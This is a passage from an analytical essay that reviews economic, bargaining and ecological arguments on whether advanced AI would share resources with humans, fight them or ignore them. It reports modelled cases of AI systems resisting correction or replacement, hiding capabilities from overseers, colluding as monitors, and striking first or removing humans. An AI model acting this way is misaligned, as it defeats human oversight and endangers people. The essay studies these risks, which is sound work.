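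Workers' wages settle at the value of the compute they save. If it takes $50 worth of compute to replace an accountant for an hour, the accountant can earn about $50 an hour, however rich the economy becomes. Wages stop rising while compute keeps growing, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. This could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and about 10²¹ for all the world's computers, which makes the computers equivalent to between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. For the distant future, he cites an estimate of 10⁵⁴ operations per second.

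In this model, workers as a group still earn at least as much as they did before AI. If a few of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as they used to, they would produce as much as before. The AI economy must therefore be getting at least that much from them, or moving them would raise total output. This argument works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Workers in a real zone would have to compete with the AI economy for land and materials. Restrepo accepts this, but replies that wages and rents together would still rise, and that people own the land as well as their labour. However, people who own no land could still end up worse off.

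Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured" in their published comment, *Discussion*. They add that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, so it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving to full automation from today's partial automation. The starting point matters a lot in the other model because, at a given level of technology, wages are the same when machines can do nothing as when they can do everything, and higher in between. If today's economy is somewhere in between, full automation could leave workers no worse off than in a world without machines, but much worse off than they are now.

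Workers could earn good wages and still have no leverage. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that after full automation their absence would make little difference. A strike would then achieve nothing. Neither model covers the case where the owners of compute, or the AI itself, could get what they wanted without paying for it.

### A bargain over resources

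*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats the relationship between humans and AI as a bargain in which each side can also hurt the other. The bargain requires no talks or contract, only that each side's behaviour affects the other and that the division of resources reflects what would happen if they stopped cooperating.

The pre-AI baseline is how well off humans were before AI existed, and the disagreement point is what each side ends up with if they reach no bargain. The disagreement point could be worse for humans than the baseline, because the AI might by then have outbid them for land and energy, or might win a conflict. Humans could therefore sensibly accept terms that were better than no deal but worse than never having built the AI. Mohseni calls a relationship mutualistic, a term from biology, only if both parties do better than they would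 without each other.

The model divides one unit of resources between humans and a single AI. It uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | the share of resources that humans get, with 1 − x going to the AI |
| x_h | the share that makes humans as well off as they were before AI |
| x̄ | the share that sustains the human labour and institutions the AI relies on |
| θ | independence, the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without human cooperation |
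| κ | capability, the AI's output per unit of resources |
| α | alignment, the weight from 0 to 1 that the AI gives to human welfare |
| γ | the cost humans can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
| δ | the fraction of their pre-AI welfare that humans lose if bargaining fails |

Human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources humans hold and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Each extra unit of resources adds less welfare than the one before. Before AI, humans held everything (x = 1) and s was 1, so their baseline welfare, b_H, was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. AI makes their resources more productive, so they can reach that baseline with a smaller share. If s rises to 5, the share they need, x_h, falls to 0.2.

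The AI produces κ(1 − x) if humans get at least x̄, and only θ times that if they get less. Suppose it gives human welfare no weight, so that α = 0. With no humans it could use all the resources itself and produce κθ. It therefore gains from a deal only if κ(1 − x) is greater than κθ, which means that x must be less than 1 − θ. Humans gain only if x is greater than x_h, and the AI gets their full cooperation only if x is at least x̄. A share that benefits both sides exists only if

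θ < 1 − max(x_h, x̄).

Capability cancels out of the condition because κ multiplies the AI's output in both cases. An AI a thousand times more capable but equally dependent on humans would be under the same pressure to share. This contradicts the claim that relative capability decides how an AI would treat humans, and it fits Butler's view that machines would be kind as long as they needed people.

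Suppose x_h is 0.2 and x̄ is 0.1. At θ = 0.7, any human share between 0.2 and 0.3 benefits both sides. If humans get 0.25, the AI produces 0.75κ, compared with 0.7κ on its own, and human welfare is about 0.71 instead of 0.632. At θ = 0.9, no share benefits both sides, because the AI would give up at most a tenth of the resources and humans need a fifth.

Humans' ability to reduce the AI's output can still protect them at θ = 0.9. If γ is 0.15, a failed bargain reduces that output from 0.9κ to 0.75κ, so the AI would rather leave humans up to a quarter of the resources than let the bargain fail. A quarter is enough to keep humans above their baseline. But if their share is 0.22, for example, the AI produces 0.78κ, less than the 0.9κ it could produce if there were no humans. The relationship is then no longer a mutualism, and the AI has a reason to look for ways to remove the threat.

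Such a threat also weakens as the AI becomes more productive. Damage equal to 15 per cent of the AI's potential output would be only 1.5 per cent if its capability grew tenfold. In the example, the AI would then concede less than 12 per cent of the resources, well short of a fifth.

In the model, comparative advantage appears as a value of θ below 1, but that is not enough to protect humans. In the trade of repairs for reports, the human's work adds the equivalent of at most five reports to the AI's 100. The AI would therefore give up at most a little under 5 per cent of the resources to keep the human working, so both could gain only if the human needed less than that to be as well off as before.

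### Why an AI that needs humans might still pay them little

Meeting the condition means only that a good deal exists, and the parties may settle on a different one. Mohseni uses the Nash solution, a standard rule from bargaining theory, which picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points. Each gain is raised to a power that represents bargaining strength, meaning advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a course of action.

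When the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it can choose the smallest human share that keeps people productive and gives them a reason to accept. In the example, x̄ = 0.1 keeps them productive and gives them welfare of about 0.39. If a failed bargain would halve their pre-AI welfare of 0.632, refusing would leave them with about 0.32, so they accept 0.39. People can end up worse off than before AI even if the AI would produce nothing without them, because they can still do the work it needs at a lower level of welfare.

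Mohseni tested the model on 16,384 combinations of parameter values. A deal that benefits both sides was possible in about 62 per cent of them, but bargaining with an AI that gave humans no weight produced such a deal in about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges chosen for the test, so they are not probabilities. In a separate illustration, the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power rise together. Humans drop below their baseline when the AI is about a third independent, although a deal that benefits both sides remains possible until the AI is two-thirds independent.

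People are in a weaker position if the AI can get their work elsewhere. Suppose it needs technicians, and either of two identical countries can supply them. If one country asks for terms that would leave it better off than no deal, the other can win the work by asking for slightly less. The price falls until the winner is no better off than it would be without a deal, however badly the AI needs technicians. If being without a deal leaves a country worse off than before AI, both countries end up worse off.

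The two countries could avoid this by bargaining together. Competition between AIs would also help them, because AIs seeking the cooperation of the same people would bid up the human share, though never above 1 − θ, the whole value of human cooperation. But copies of one AI model might not compete with each other.

A group that controls something irreplaceable, such as chip production, can do far better than everyone else. Mohseni considers a case in which 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI depends on. This elite stays above its baseline until the AI is 92 per cent independent, even if the AI gives human welfare no weight. The rest of the population needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above its baseline when the AI is only half independent. Most of that gap comes from Mohseni's assumption that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If both were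 set at the elite's levels, the majority would also need no alignment when the AI is half independent. But the assumption is plausible for people whom the AI can easily replace.

### How much an independent AI would have to care

Now suppose the AI is fully independent (θ = 1) and humans cannot impose any cost on it (γ = 0). Every unit of resources it leaves to humans reduces its own output, so it will leave them enough only if it gives their welfare some weight.

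Leaving humans a share x costs the AI κx of output, which counts with weight 1 − α. In return it gets human welfare, u_H(x), which counts with weight α. It does better with humans than without them only if

α u_H(x) > (1 − α) κx.

To be above their baseline, humans must have a share larger than x_h. Since extra resources add less and less to their welfare, welfare per unit of resources at such a share is at most b_H / x_h. Putting this into the inequality and solving for α gives a lower bound:

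α > κx_h / (κx_h + b_H).

With x_h = 0.2 and b_H = 0.632, alignment must be at least about 0.76 for κ = 10, 0.97 for κ = 100 and 0.997 for κ = 1,000. These minimums hold for any bargaining rule. If the AI also has all the bargaining power, it stops giving humans resources once the next unit is worth more to it as output than as human welfare. Humans then need alignment of about 0.84, 0.98 and 0.998, respectively.

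These figures look more precise than they are, because α depends on the units used to measure output and welfare. If the unit of output were ten times as large, the first AI would have κ = 1 and a minimum alignment of 0.24, even though the AI and its behaviour would be the same. The figure of 0.97 is therefore not a target for AI developers. Mohseni claims only that, in any fixed units, the minimum alignment approaches 1 as capability grows.

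That claim depends on the AI's use for resources growing without limit relative to humans' use for them, which requires an insatiable goal, one that more resources always serve better. It also depends on how productive humans become. If s grows as fast as κ, then x_h shrinks as fast as κ grows, and κx_h stays the same. If both rose a hundredfold from κ = 10 and s = 5, humans would need only 0.2 per cent of the resources, and the minimum alignment would still be 0.76. Mohseni doubts that this could continue for long, because people need some land, food and energy whatever the technology. An AI that gives human welfare no weight would still have no reason to give up even a small amount of resources for humans.

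The model also assumes, without proving it, that as AI becomes more capable, it becomes more independent, becomes harder to hurt and gains bargaining power, while humans have more to lose from conflict. Cotra and Lee disagree about the first of these assumptions, at least on timing. Mohseni acknowledges that if the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from humans, then δ = 0 and humans keep their baseline. The partnership would be over, but people would be no worse off than before AI.

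In one extension, people value both resources and the ability to correct the AI. An AI with a goal has a reason to resist correction, and that reason grows stronger as correction becomes more effective. An AI that resisted would leave people below their baseline even if it could meet their material needs with few resources. In this version, some alignment is necessary even if the AI's goal is limited, though the amount required no longer rises with capability.

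### Whether that care would last

An AI that cares about humans gives up resources that a less caring one would keep. Mohseni considers a population of AI variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep, where aligned variants leave a share x_a to humans and misaligned ones leave nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability q and take a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if σq is less than x_a. If x_a is 0.2, monitors that caught half of the misaligned variants and took half their resources would keep them in check, because the expected loss of 0.25 is greater than 0.2. If detection fell to 30 per cent, the expected loss would be 0.15 and the misaligned variants would take over.

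The danger is greater if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, because misaligned ones don't report each other. In the example, misaligned variants then die out if their share of the population is below 20 per cent and take over if it is above that. Developers who retire badly behaved systems also count as monitors. This is somewhat reassuring because developers currently decide which systems get copied, but they can only sanction behaviour they can detect. In another part of the model, where humans would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, both aligned and misaligned systems hide their abilities if hiding them is easy enough, because both value continuing to operate.

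People could also stop development while they still have leverage. Mohseni shows that they might do so even when both sides would gain from continuing, because a stronger AI would have no reason to keep its earlier promises. Moderate alignment can make this worse. In one set of cases, humans stop despite the mutual gains 65 per cent of the time if the AI has no alignment, and 86 per cent if its alignment is 0.8. A more aligned AI offers better terms at the start, so people have more to lose later. The problem disappears only when alignment is almost perfect or the AI can bind itself to its promises in advance.

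### Institutions that need people

Governments and companies also protect people, perhaps partly because they need them. Mohseni draws on *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and coauthors argue that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought. This reason disappears as AI takes over that work, even if no AI turns against humans.

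Mohseni cites the political scientist Michael Ross, who found in 2001 that governments that depend little on their citizens' taxes, such as those funded by oil, tend to be less accountable to them. A government that drew most of its revenue from data centres would be in a similar position. Thompson and colleagues worry that the shareholders of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power and leave workers dependent on redistribution.

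Smith disagrees. He thinks it unlikely that a few owners of AI, with armies of robots, could overthrow governments and let most people starve, because societies seem not to allow such outcomes. Kulveit's argument doesn't require a coup, though, since governments could stay in office and gradually lose their reasons to listen to citizens. But Kulveit and his coauthors also say that needing people is only part of why institutions serve them. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one. Institutions built while people are needed can evidently outlast some of that need, although no government has yet operated entirely without human work.

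Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could bring workers significant gains, but that society would have to give up a growing fraction of its output. As that fraction grew, society would be more tempted to end the policy, and the people it protected would also become easier to ignore.

Law might protect humans better than being needed would, since it can protect people who have nothing to offer. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that a law which all parties accept matters more than shared values, and that under such a law humans could live on income from what they own. Mohseni replies that someone has to enforce the law. If humans no longer have any leverage, the enforcer must be either another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about humans, or a constraint built into the AI, which is a form of alignment. Mohseni recommends that people set up binding commitments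 while they can still halt the development of more independent AI, because any terms they negotiate later will reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

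## Whether humans and AI of similar power would fight

According to the relative-capability claim, AI systems about as capable as humans would compete with them. But competition can be peaceful, as when two bakeries on the same street compete for customers until one closes. Similar ability would lead to a fight only if it made humans and AI want the same scarce things and stopped them from dividing those things peacefully.

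### Competition between species

In ecology, two species compete when both use something that is in short supply. A species' niche is the range of conditions it can live in and the resources it uses, and two species compete more strongly the more their niches overlap. In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause grew pairs of single-celled *Paramecium* species together in tubes. When both species ate the same floating bacteria, one died out. The species that died out in that pairing survived when Gause grew it with one that fed mostly on yeast at the bottom of the tube. Ecologists use the term competitive exclusion for cases where two species depend on the same limited resource in the same way and the one that uses it better eventually replaces the other.

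The standard equations for competition between two species compare how much an extra rival harms a species with how much an extra member of its own kind does. Suppose each species would level off at 100 individuals if it lived alone. If an extra rival does half as much harm to each species as an extra member of its own kind, both populations settle at about 67. But if a rival does 1.2 times as much harm to one species and half as much to the other, the first species dies out. The equations contain no term for intelligence, and neither species has to attack the other.

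Very unequal species can also compete. Ants and rodents in the Arizona desert both eat seeds, and when ecologists fenced the rodents out of some plots in the 1970s, the ants there at first became more numerous. Ants therefore compete with much cleverer animals when both want the same food, even though defenders of the relative-capability claim often compare humans facing a superior AI to ants.

Competition can be deadly even without fighting. Grey squirrels have replaced red squirrels across most of England, mainly by eating the same food and spreading a virus that kills the reds. Researchers consider similar explanations for why the Neanderthals disappeared. If an AI outbid humans for what they need, many people could die without a war.

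### What humans and AI both use

Humans and AI overlap most in their use of energy, since the electricity that runs a data centre could also heat homes. AI needs land for power stations and data centres, and humans also need it for farms. Both use many of the same materials, such as copper and steel. People have much less need for advanced AI chips, because their ordinary computers mostly run on other hardware, and an AI has no direct use for food or oxygen.

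Money widens the overlap because an AI with an income could bid against people for almost anything on sale. Political influence is harder to share than electricity, because people and AIs can build more power stations but cannot both have the final say over how much land data centres may occupy.

An AI needs electricity even before it reaches human ability, but reaching it makes the AI better able to compete for the supply. Greater ability could increase the AI's demand for energy by giving it more uses for energy, or ease the shortage if the AI helped to build fusion reactors.

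### Why a deal usually beats a war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why wars keep happening even though they harm both sides. Because war destroys some of what the two sides want, there should be a way to divide what they want that both prefer to fighting.

Suppose humans and an AI dispute resources worth 1 in total, and the winner of a war would take everything. Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning, and let *c*_A and *c*_H be the costs of the war to the AI and to humans. War is then worth *p* − *c*_A to the AI and 1 − *p* − *c*_H to humans. Both sides prefer a peaceful division that gives the AI a share *x* if

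*p* − *c*_A < *x* < *p* + *c*_H.

If the AI has an even chance of winning and each side would lose 0.1 of the value at stake by fighting, whoever wins, war is worth 0.4 to each of them. Any split that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both. If the AI's chance of winning were 0.8, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9. The AI would get more, but the range would still be 0.2 wide, the sum of the two sides' losses from fighting. Relative strength affects the terms of a deal but not whether one is possible, so parity alone does not produce war.

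Equal power may even make peace more likely, because an evenly matched war is likely to be long and destructive, and greater expected losses widen the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. The philosopher Simon Goldstein notes in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) that the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power becomes extreme, which is why models of strategic conflict don't apply to people who step on ant-hills.

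Under the model, some deal is better than war, but humans might not like it. If the AI were certain to win, humans would accept any share, however small, to avoid the cost of fighting, and they could get at most a tenth.

### How bargaining can fail

Fearon identified two main reasons why rational parties might still fight. They may disagree about who would win, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

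Suppose humans think the AI has a 0.5 chance of winning, but the AI thinks its chance is 0.8. Humans will concede at most 0.6, and the AI will accept no less than 0.7, so no division satisfies both. This happens whenever the AI's estimate of its chance exceeds the humans' estimate by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, which are 0.2 here.

The two sides could try to settle the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each would get a better deal by exaggerating its strength. Some advantages also disappear once revealed. If an AI proved it could shut down a power grid by showing engineers the flaw it would exploit, the engineers could try to fix the flaw. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) conclude in *Causes of War* that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the parties have different information about the balance of power.

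Such disagreement makes war possible but not certain. In *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. He compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a coin came up heads.

A failure of trust can cause war even if both sides agree on the odds. Suppose the disputed resources yield 1 in each of two equal periods, and the AI's chance of winning will rise from 0.3 in the first period to 0.95 in the second. War still reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 a period. If humans fight now, they can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 in each period, or 1.2 in total. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 1 in the first period. In the second period the AI could get 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 by fighting, so it will leave them at most 0.15. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.15 to humans, and they do better by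 attacking at once.

Both sides would gain if the AI could make a binding promise to give humans 0.3 in the second period. Humans could then get up to 1.3 in total, and the AI would get at least 0.7, compared with the 0.4 it would get from an early war. But once the AI is strong, it can get more by breaking the promise. Humans in Mohseni's model sometimes halt AI development for the same reason.

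A smaller shift in power need not cause a war. If the AI's chance rose only to 0.85, humans could keep up to 0.25 in the second period, and peace could be worth 1.25 to them. In the original example, humans attack while they are much stronger than the AI, because they expect it to overtake them by a wide margin. The danger of war can therefore come well before the two sides are equally strong.

### Goldstein's case for expecting war

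Goldstein argues that both failures would be unusually likely between humans and AIs of roughly human power. He gives many reasons why the odds of victory would be hard to estimate. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test cannot be converted into its chance of winning a war, and developers know little about how their systems reach decisions. The two sides would have no earlier wars with each other to learn from, and biological weapons might not harm a machine.

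Uncertainty alone doesn't prevent a deal, because both sides could still agree on the odds. But Goldstein thinks humans and AIs might draw different conclusions from the same evidence. He also expects many people to assume that AIs will always be docile, and so to treat a human victory as certain. With the costs used above, such people would concede at most 0.1, while an AI that thought the odds were even would accept no less than 0.4.

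Power could shift rapidly because AI systems improve fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may help design their own successors. Goldstein cites work by Fearon suggesting that rational parties can often bargain through gradual shifts in power, so sudden shifts are more dangerous. He compares the situation to Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, before Iraq could build a weapon.

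The evidence for sudden jumps in AI capability is weaker than it looks, because a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can make steady progress look abrupt. As long as people ran the power stations an AI relied on, its chance of winning a fight with humans might rise later and more slowly than its test scores.

Some bargains would themselves shift power. Humans might want an AI to accept an off-switch, but this would weaken the AI in every later negotiation. An AI might want permission to improve itself, but if humans allowed even a little self-improvement, they would face a slightly stronger opponent. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either issue.

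His remaining worry is that a war would be hard to limit once it began. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities or refrain from using poison gas without signing an agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this by focal points, conspicuous stopping places that each side expects the other to recognise, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Focal points usually work because both sides have something similar to lose. AIs might have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return, and their data centres might be in human cities. This argument is more about how far a war would spread than whether it would start, although fear of a total war could make either side more willing to strike first.

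Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on their growth, and making AIs more like humans, perhaps by giving them bodies or a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. Similarity could help the two sides predict each other and agree on limits. But AIs with bodies and a territory would also share more needs with people, so the two sides could compete more.

### Whether humans and AIs would form two sides

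A war between "humanity" and "AI" requires each side to act together. When Goldstein posted the introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* online, one reader objected that neither humans nor AIs seemed likely to unify. Goldstein replied that the paper discusses whether AIs would be unified but doesn't settle the question. His argument requires only that one AI, or several acting together, become powerful enough to rival human states.

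He suggests that AIs could learn to act together gradually, starting with strikes against companies that use their labour and moving on to joint research, police forces and taxes. They might also fight a civil war without having their own government. Salib and Goldstein (2026) add in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that millions of copies of one AI could act as a single decision-maker if they had identical goals and could coordinate.

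This is plausible for copies that pursue one shared goal, but not for AIs that want different things. These AIs could ally with humans, who also have conflicts with each other. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's theory to states and sees a significant risk that one would attack another to stop it from building superintelligence first. AIs would probably fight on both sides of such a war.

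A divided group can find it harder to organise a conflict. Goldstein borrows Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who faces a mob of twenty. The mob could overpower him, but only if its members coordinated. Goldstein therefore suggests building AIs with a wide range of designs, so that they would find it harder to act together against humans.

Division can also make conflict more likely, because those who start a fight may not bear the harm it causes. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI company gets the benefit of shutting down a misaligned AI, while the risk of retaliation falls mostly on everyone else. In the example with even odds, suppose the company decides for humanity but bears only 0.01 of the 0.1 that humans would lose by fighting. It will concede at most 0.51 instead of 0.6. The range of acceptable deals shrinks by almost half, so a much smaller disagreement about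 the odds is enough to eliminate it.

Another reader doubted that people could negotiate with an AI any more than with a hurricane. Bargaining in Fearon's sense requires each side to adjust its behaviour to how the other will respond, which is possible without conversation. An AI that plans ahead can do this, but no deal would be possible with a system that carries on regardless of the consequences.

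Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that bargaining failures might persist even between superintelligent agents aligned with the people they serve.

### Contracts and property rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein think the law could make peace more attractive. They start from current law, under which an AI is its owner's property. If an AI shares 40 per cent of a company's goals, the company has a strong incentive to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. If the AI is capable enough, it has an equally strong incentive to resist.

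They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by acting against the other, though both would be better off if neither did. Each side can either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. Each side gets 3,000 if both ignore each other and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

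The result depends on assumptions about what each side gains, such as that striking first is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better, but they chose this one partly because it is the hardest kind to escape.

A treaty between the two sides wouldn't solve the problem, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. A right not to be deleted could help, but only under some assumptions. Humans would have to leave an AI more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for it, and keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to ignoring it. They can do both if exploiting the AI yields 5,000, but not if it yields only 3,999.

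Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Courts can enforce small exchanges like this one, and both sides gain from them. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

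The calculation treats a distant gain as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting later gains would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. But if each exchange counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and trade never beats attacking. For trade to be better, the discount has to be below 0.06 per cent per exchange. If exchanges are daily, that is about 20 per cent a year, and a fairly patient AI could discount the future by less than that. The discount also has to include the chance that trade will end, so an AI that expected its owner to replace it next month would be over the limit.

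Trust would still matter, because if each side expects the other to attack, attacking remains the best response. If peaceful trade is worth 10,000 to each side, cooperating is the better choice when the other side is more than about 17 per cent likely to cooperate. If trade is worth only 5,001, the required likelihood is 99.9 per cent. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights could help here too, because it would show them that humans intended to cooperate.

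Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that granting rights would make no difference if the first AI that people considered for them were too powerful. An AI that could defeat humans with almost no damage or risk to itself would have little to lose from a war, and one with unlimited time, energy and computing power would have nothing to gain from trade. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI would have to be extraordinarily capable to reach this point, although they accept that trade could fail earlier if AIs and humans competed for something like energy.

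Rights could also help an AI become powerful enough that it no longer needed to trade with humans. It might keep the peace for years while it earned money, use the money to gain power, and then attack. People who foresaw this would have a reason to revoke its rights early, and the AI would have a reason to attack before they could.

Salib and Goldstein would address the danger by attaching duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight, with severe penalties for even minor violations. A court could punish an AI that owns property by taking some of it away. They also suggest ways to deter an attack, such as an off-switch that works only some of the time or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if humans were about to lose. These measures would have to keep pace with the AI's growing power, or they would only delay the conflict.

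### Whether well-matched rivals fight more

Some theories of international relations predict that states of equal power deter each other. Power transition theory instead predicts that war is most likely when a rising state catches up with the leading one, particularly if the rising state dislikes the existing order. Goldstein notes that a productive trading relationship could make the rising state more content, which would be a reason to make contracts with AIs.

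Similar power seems to play some part in whether states go to war. The political scientists A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler studied rivalries between great powers from 1860 onwards and found major wars only where one rival was overtaking the other. But about half of those cases led to no war, and there were few cases. The United States overtook Britain around 1900 without fighting it. Stuart Bremer studied a much larger set of pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and found that war was less likely when one state was overwhelmingly stronger, but that sharing a border made a bigger difference. This suggests that where humans and AI operate and what they both want deserve at least as much attention as how closely their abilities match.

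Animals give clearer evidence that an even match leads to escalation. On the Scottish island of Rum, red deer stags that compete for females often begin by roaring at each other, then walk side by side, and lock antlers only if neither backs down. Many contests end before a fight, which is most likely between closely matched stags. This fits Fearon's account, because roaring and walking side by side help the stags judge who would probably win, and this is hardest to judge when they are nearly equal.

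Biologists have another explanation for why evenly matched contests last longer. An animal might ignore its opponent's strength and give up when it is exhausted. Weak animals give up sooner, and an animal facing a much stronger rival is usually weak, so unequal contests tend to be short. Under either explanation, the stags already want the same females, so their behaviour shows how evenly matched rivals settle an existing dispute and doesn't show that being evenly matched creates one.

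Contests between species are a closer comparison, and they follow a different pattern. In 2006, Emiliano Donadio and Steven Buskirk found that carnivores of different species killed each other most often when the difference in their size was intermediate, particularly when they ate similar prey. Killings were less common when the species were close in size or very different. A somewhat larger carnivore can kill a competitor at modest risk and still has a reason to do so. Body size is a poor stand-in for intelligence, and carnivores can't negotiate agreements. But if AI followed the same pattern, the risk of violence would be greatest after it had overtaken humans and while it still wanted what they had.

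## Whether an AI that does not need humans would leave them alone

An AI that was self-sufficient and far more capable than humans would have no use for their work. According to the relative-capability claim, it would ignore them, much as people ignore ants. Schmidhuber uses the ant comparison to predict that AI would ignore humans, but Hawking uses the same comparison to warn that AI could destroy them without malice.

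### What "ignoring" can mean

People's indifference to ants has at least three outcomes. Ants in a remote forest may never come across a person. Ants in a valley drown when a power company fills a reservoir. Ants in a kitchen die because someone wants them gone and poisons them.

An AI could avoid all contact with humans only if it left alone everything they depend on, including the air and the sunlight that reaches Earth. It would need goals it could achieve just as well elsewhere, or with so few resources that people wouldn't notice the loss. It would also need to expect no threat from people.

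Harm as a side effect requires much less. The AI only has to use the Earth or the Sun on a large scale and give no weight to the effects on people.

An AI would deliberately remove people only if it saw them as an obstacle, which it could do even if it wanted nothing on Earth. For example, an AI that operated entirely in the asteroid belt might still attack Earth if it expected people to send a rival after it.

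Schmidhuber told BCG that people don't kill ants just because they are smarter than ants, and that all the world's ants still weigh about as much as all its humans. The second claim probably overstates the weight of ants. *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022) describes a surprising degree of uncertainty about how many ants there are, and the count it discusses put their total weight at about a fifth of humanity's. That is still a great many ants, so Schmidhuber is right that a smarter species has not wiped them out.

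But a species can survive while many of its members die. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* cites recent studies that found marked declines in insects and other land arthropods, a group that includes ants. Unlike people, ants breed quickly and can live in the cracks of a pavement. Humans also need breathable air and living soil, so they have their own reasons to preserve much of what ants need. Machines might have no such reasons, and if oxygen rusts them, as Schmidhuber says, they would have a reason to want less of it.

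### Why people don't trade with ants

When someone suggests that a powerful AI might trade with humans, the usual reply is that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, thinks this reply misunderstands the reason, which is that people can't tell ants what they want or that they would pay for it. Ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for and mostly can't take by force, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, checking walls for smoke, or leaving a house before its owner kills them.

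She estimates what ants would charge to clean the floor of a small cafeteria. At 2 milligrams of food per ant per day, a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms, which costs about $3 if the ants accept sugar. She raises this to $5 because foraging ants usually collect more than they eat. She supposes that a colony of meat ants takes three weeks to strip the 1.5-kilogram carcass of a bandicoot, a small marsupial. That is about 70 grams a day, more than the 50 grams of crumbs she thinks might fall on the cafeteria floor. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour, so the ants would be cheaper if the job took a person more than nine minutes.

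The estimate is rough because it combines the wages of a million ants with the work of a colony whose size Grace doesn't give. The ants would also eat 40 times the weight of the crumbs they removed. But Grace thinks cleaning floors is among the jobs where ants have the least advantage, and that ants would be far better value cleaning the outside of a skyscraper.

Grace concludes that the main obstacle to trading with ants is that people cannot talk to them, and that an AI would not have this problem with people. Some of her readers disagreed that communication is the main obstacle. To clean a floor on request, ants would have to understand the request, remember it and organise themselves to carry it out, and a shared language would not give them those abilities. An AI might similarly find people slow and unreliable by its own standards.

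Yudkowsky objects to Grace's argument because he expects humans to be too inefficient for machines to hire. In the film *The Matrix*, machines use human bodies to generate electricity. He points out that the machines could talk to people, and that some people would reliably pedal a generator for pay, but the machines still wouldn't hire them because there are cheaper ways to make electricity. He expects the same of every job, because some machine could do it with fewer resources than a human needs.

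Grace accepts that AI will probably eventually do everything people can do, and that people would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people. But she sees no reason for this to happen at the same time as AI becomes very powerful, so people might remain useful for some niche tasks for a while.

Even people with no useful skills could offer to get out of the way. If ants could understand a warning about the reservoir, they could move before the water rose. Under such a deal, people would be displaced instead of killed, but only if they had somewhere else to go. At most, the deal would save the AI the effort of removing them by force, which might be very little.

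### The case against being left alone

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, has argued that an AI with no concern for humans or other sentient life would kill them all. His argument has four main premises.

1. More resources would help an AI to achieve almost any goal.
2. Humans occupy and use resources, and are themselves made of useful matter.
3. A far stronger AI could take these resources at little cost.
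4. Humans who have built one superintelligent AI could build another, which might threaten the first.

The first three premises imply that people would die as a side effect of the AI's projects, while the fourth gives the AI a reason to remove them deliberately. Soares says the argument applies only to an AI that is truly indifferent. He has other reasons for expecting developers to build one.

In support of the second premise, Soares cites from memory a calculation that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as sunlight delivers to it in a day. Estimates of the world's plant matter imply a similar figure, about seven for an average square metre of land. The gain from burning it seems small, since an AI could get as much energy by collecting sunlight from the same land for a week. Soares answers that the AI could burn the forest and collect the sunlight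 too, and that an indifferent AI would have no reason to forgo even a small gain.

### Whether most goals lead to a search for power

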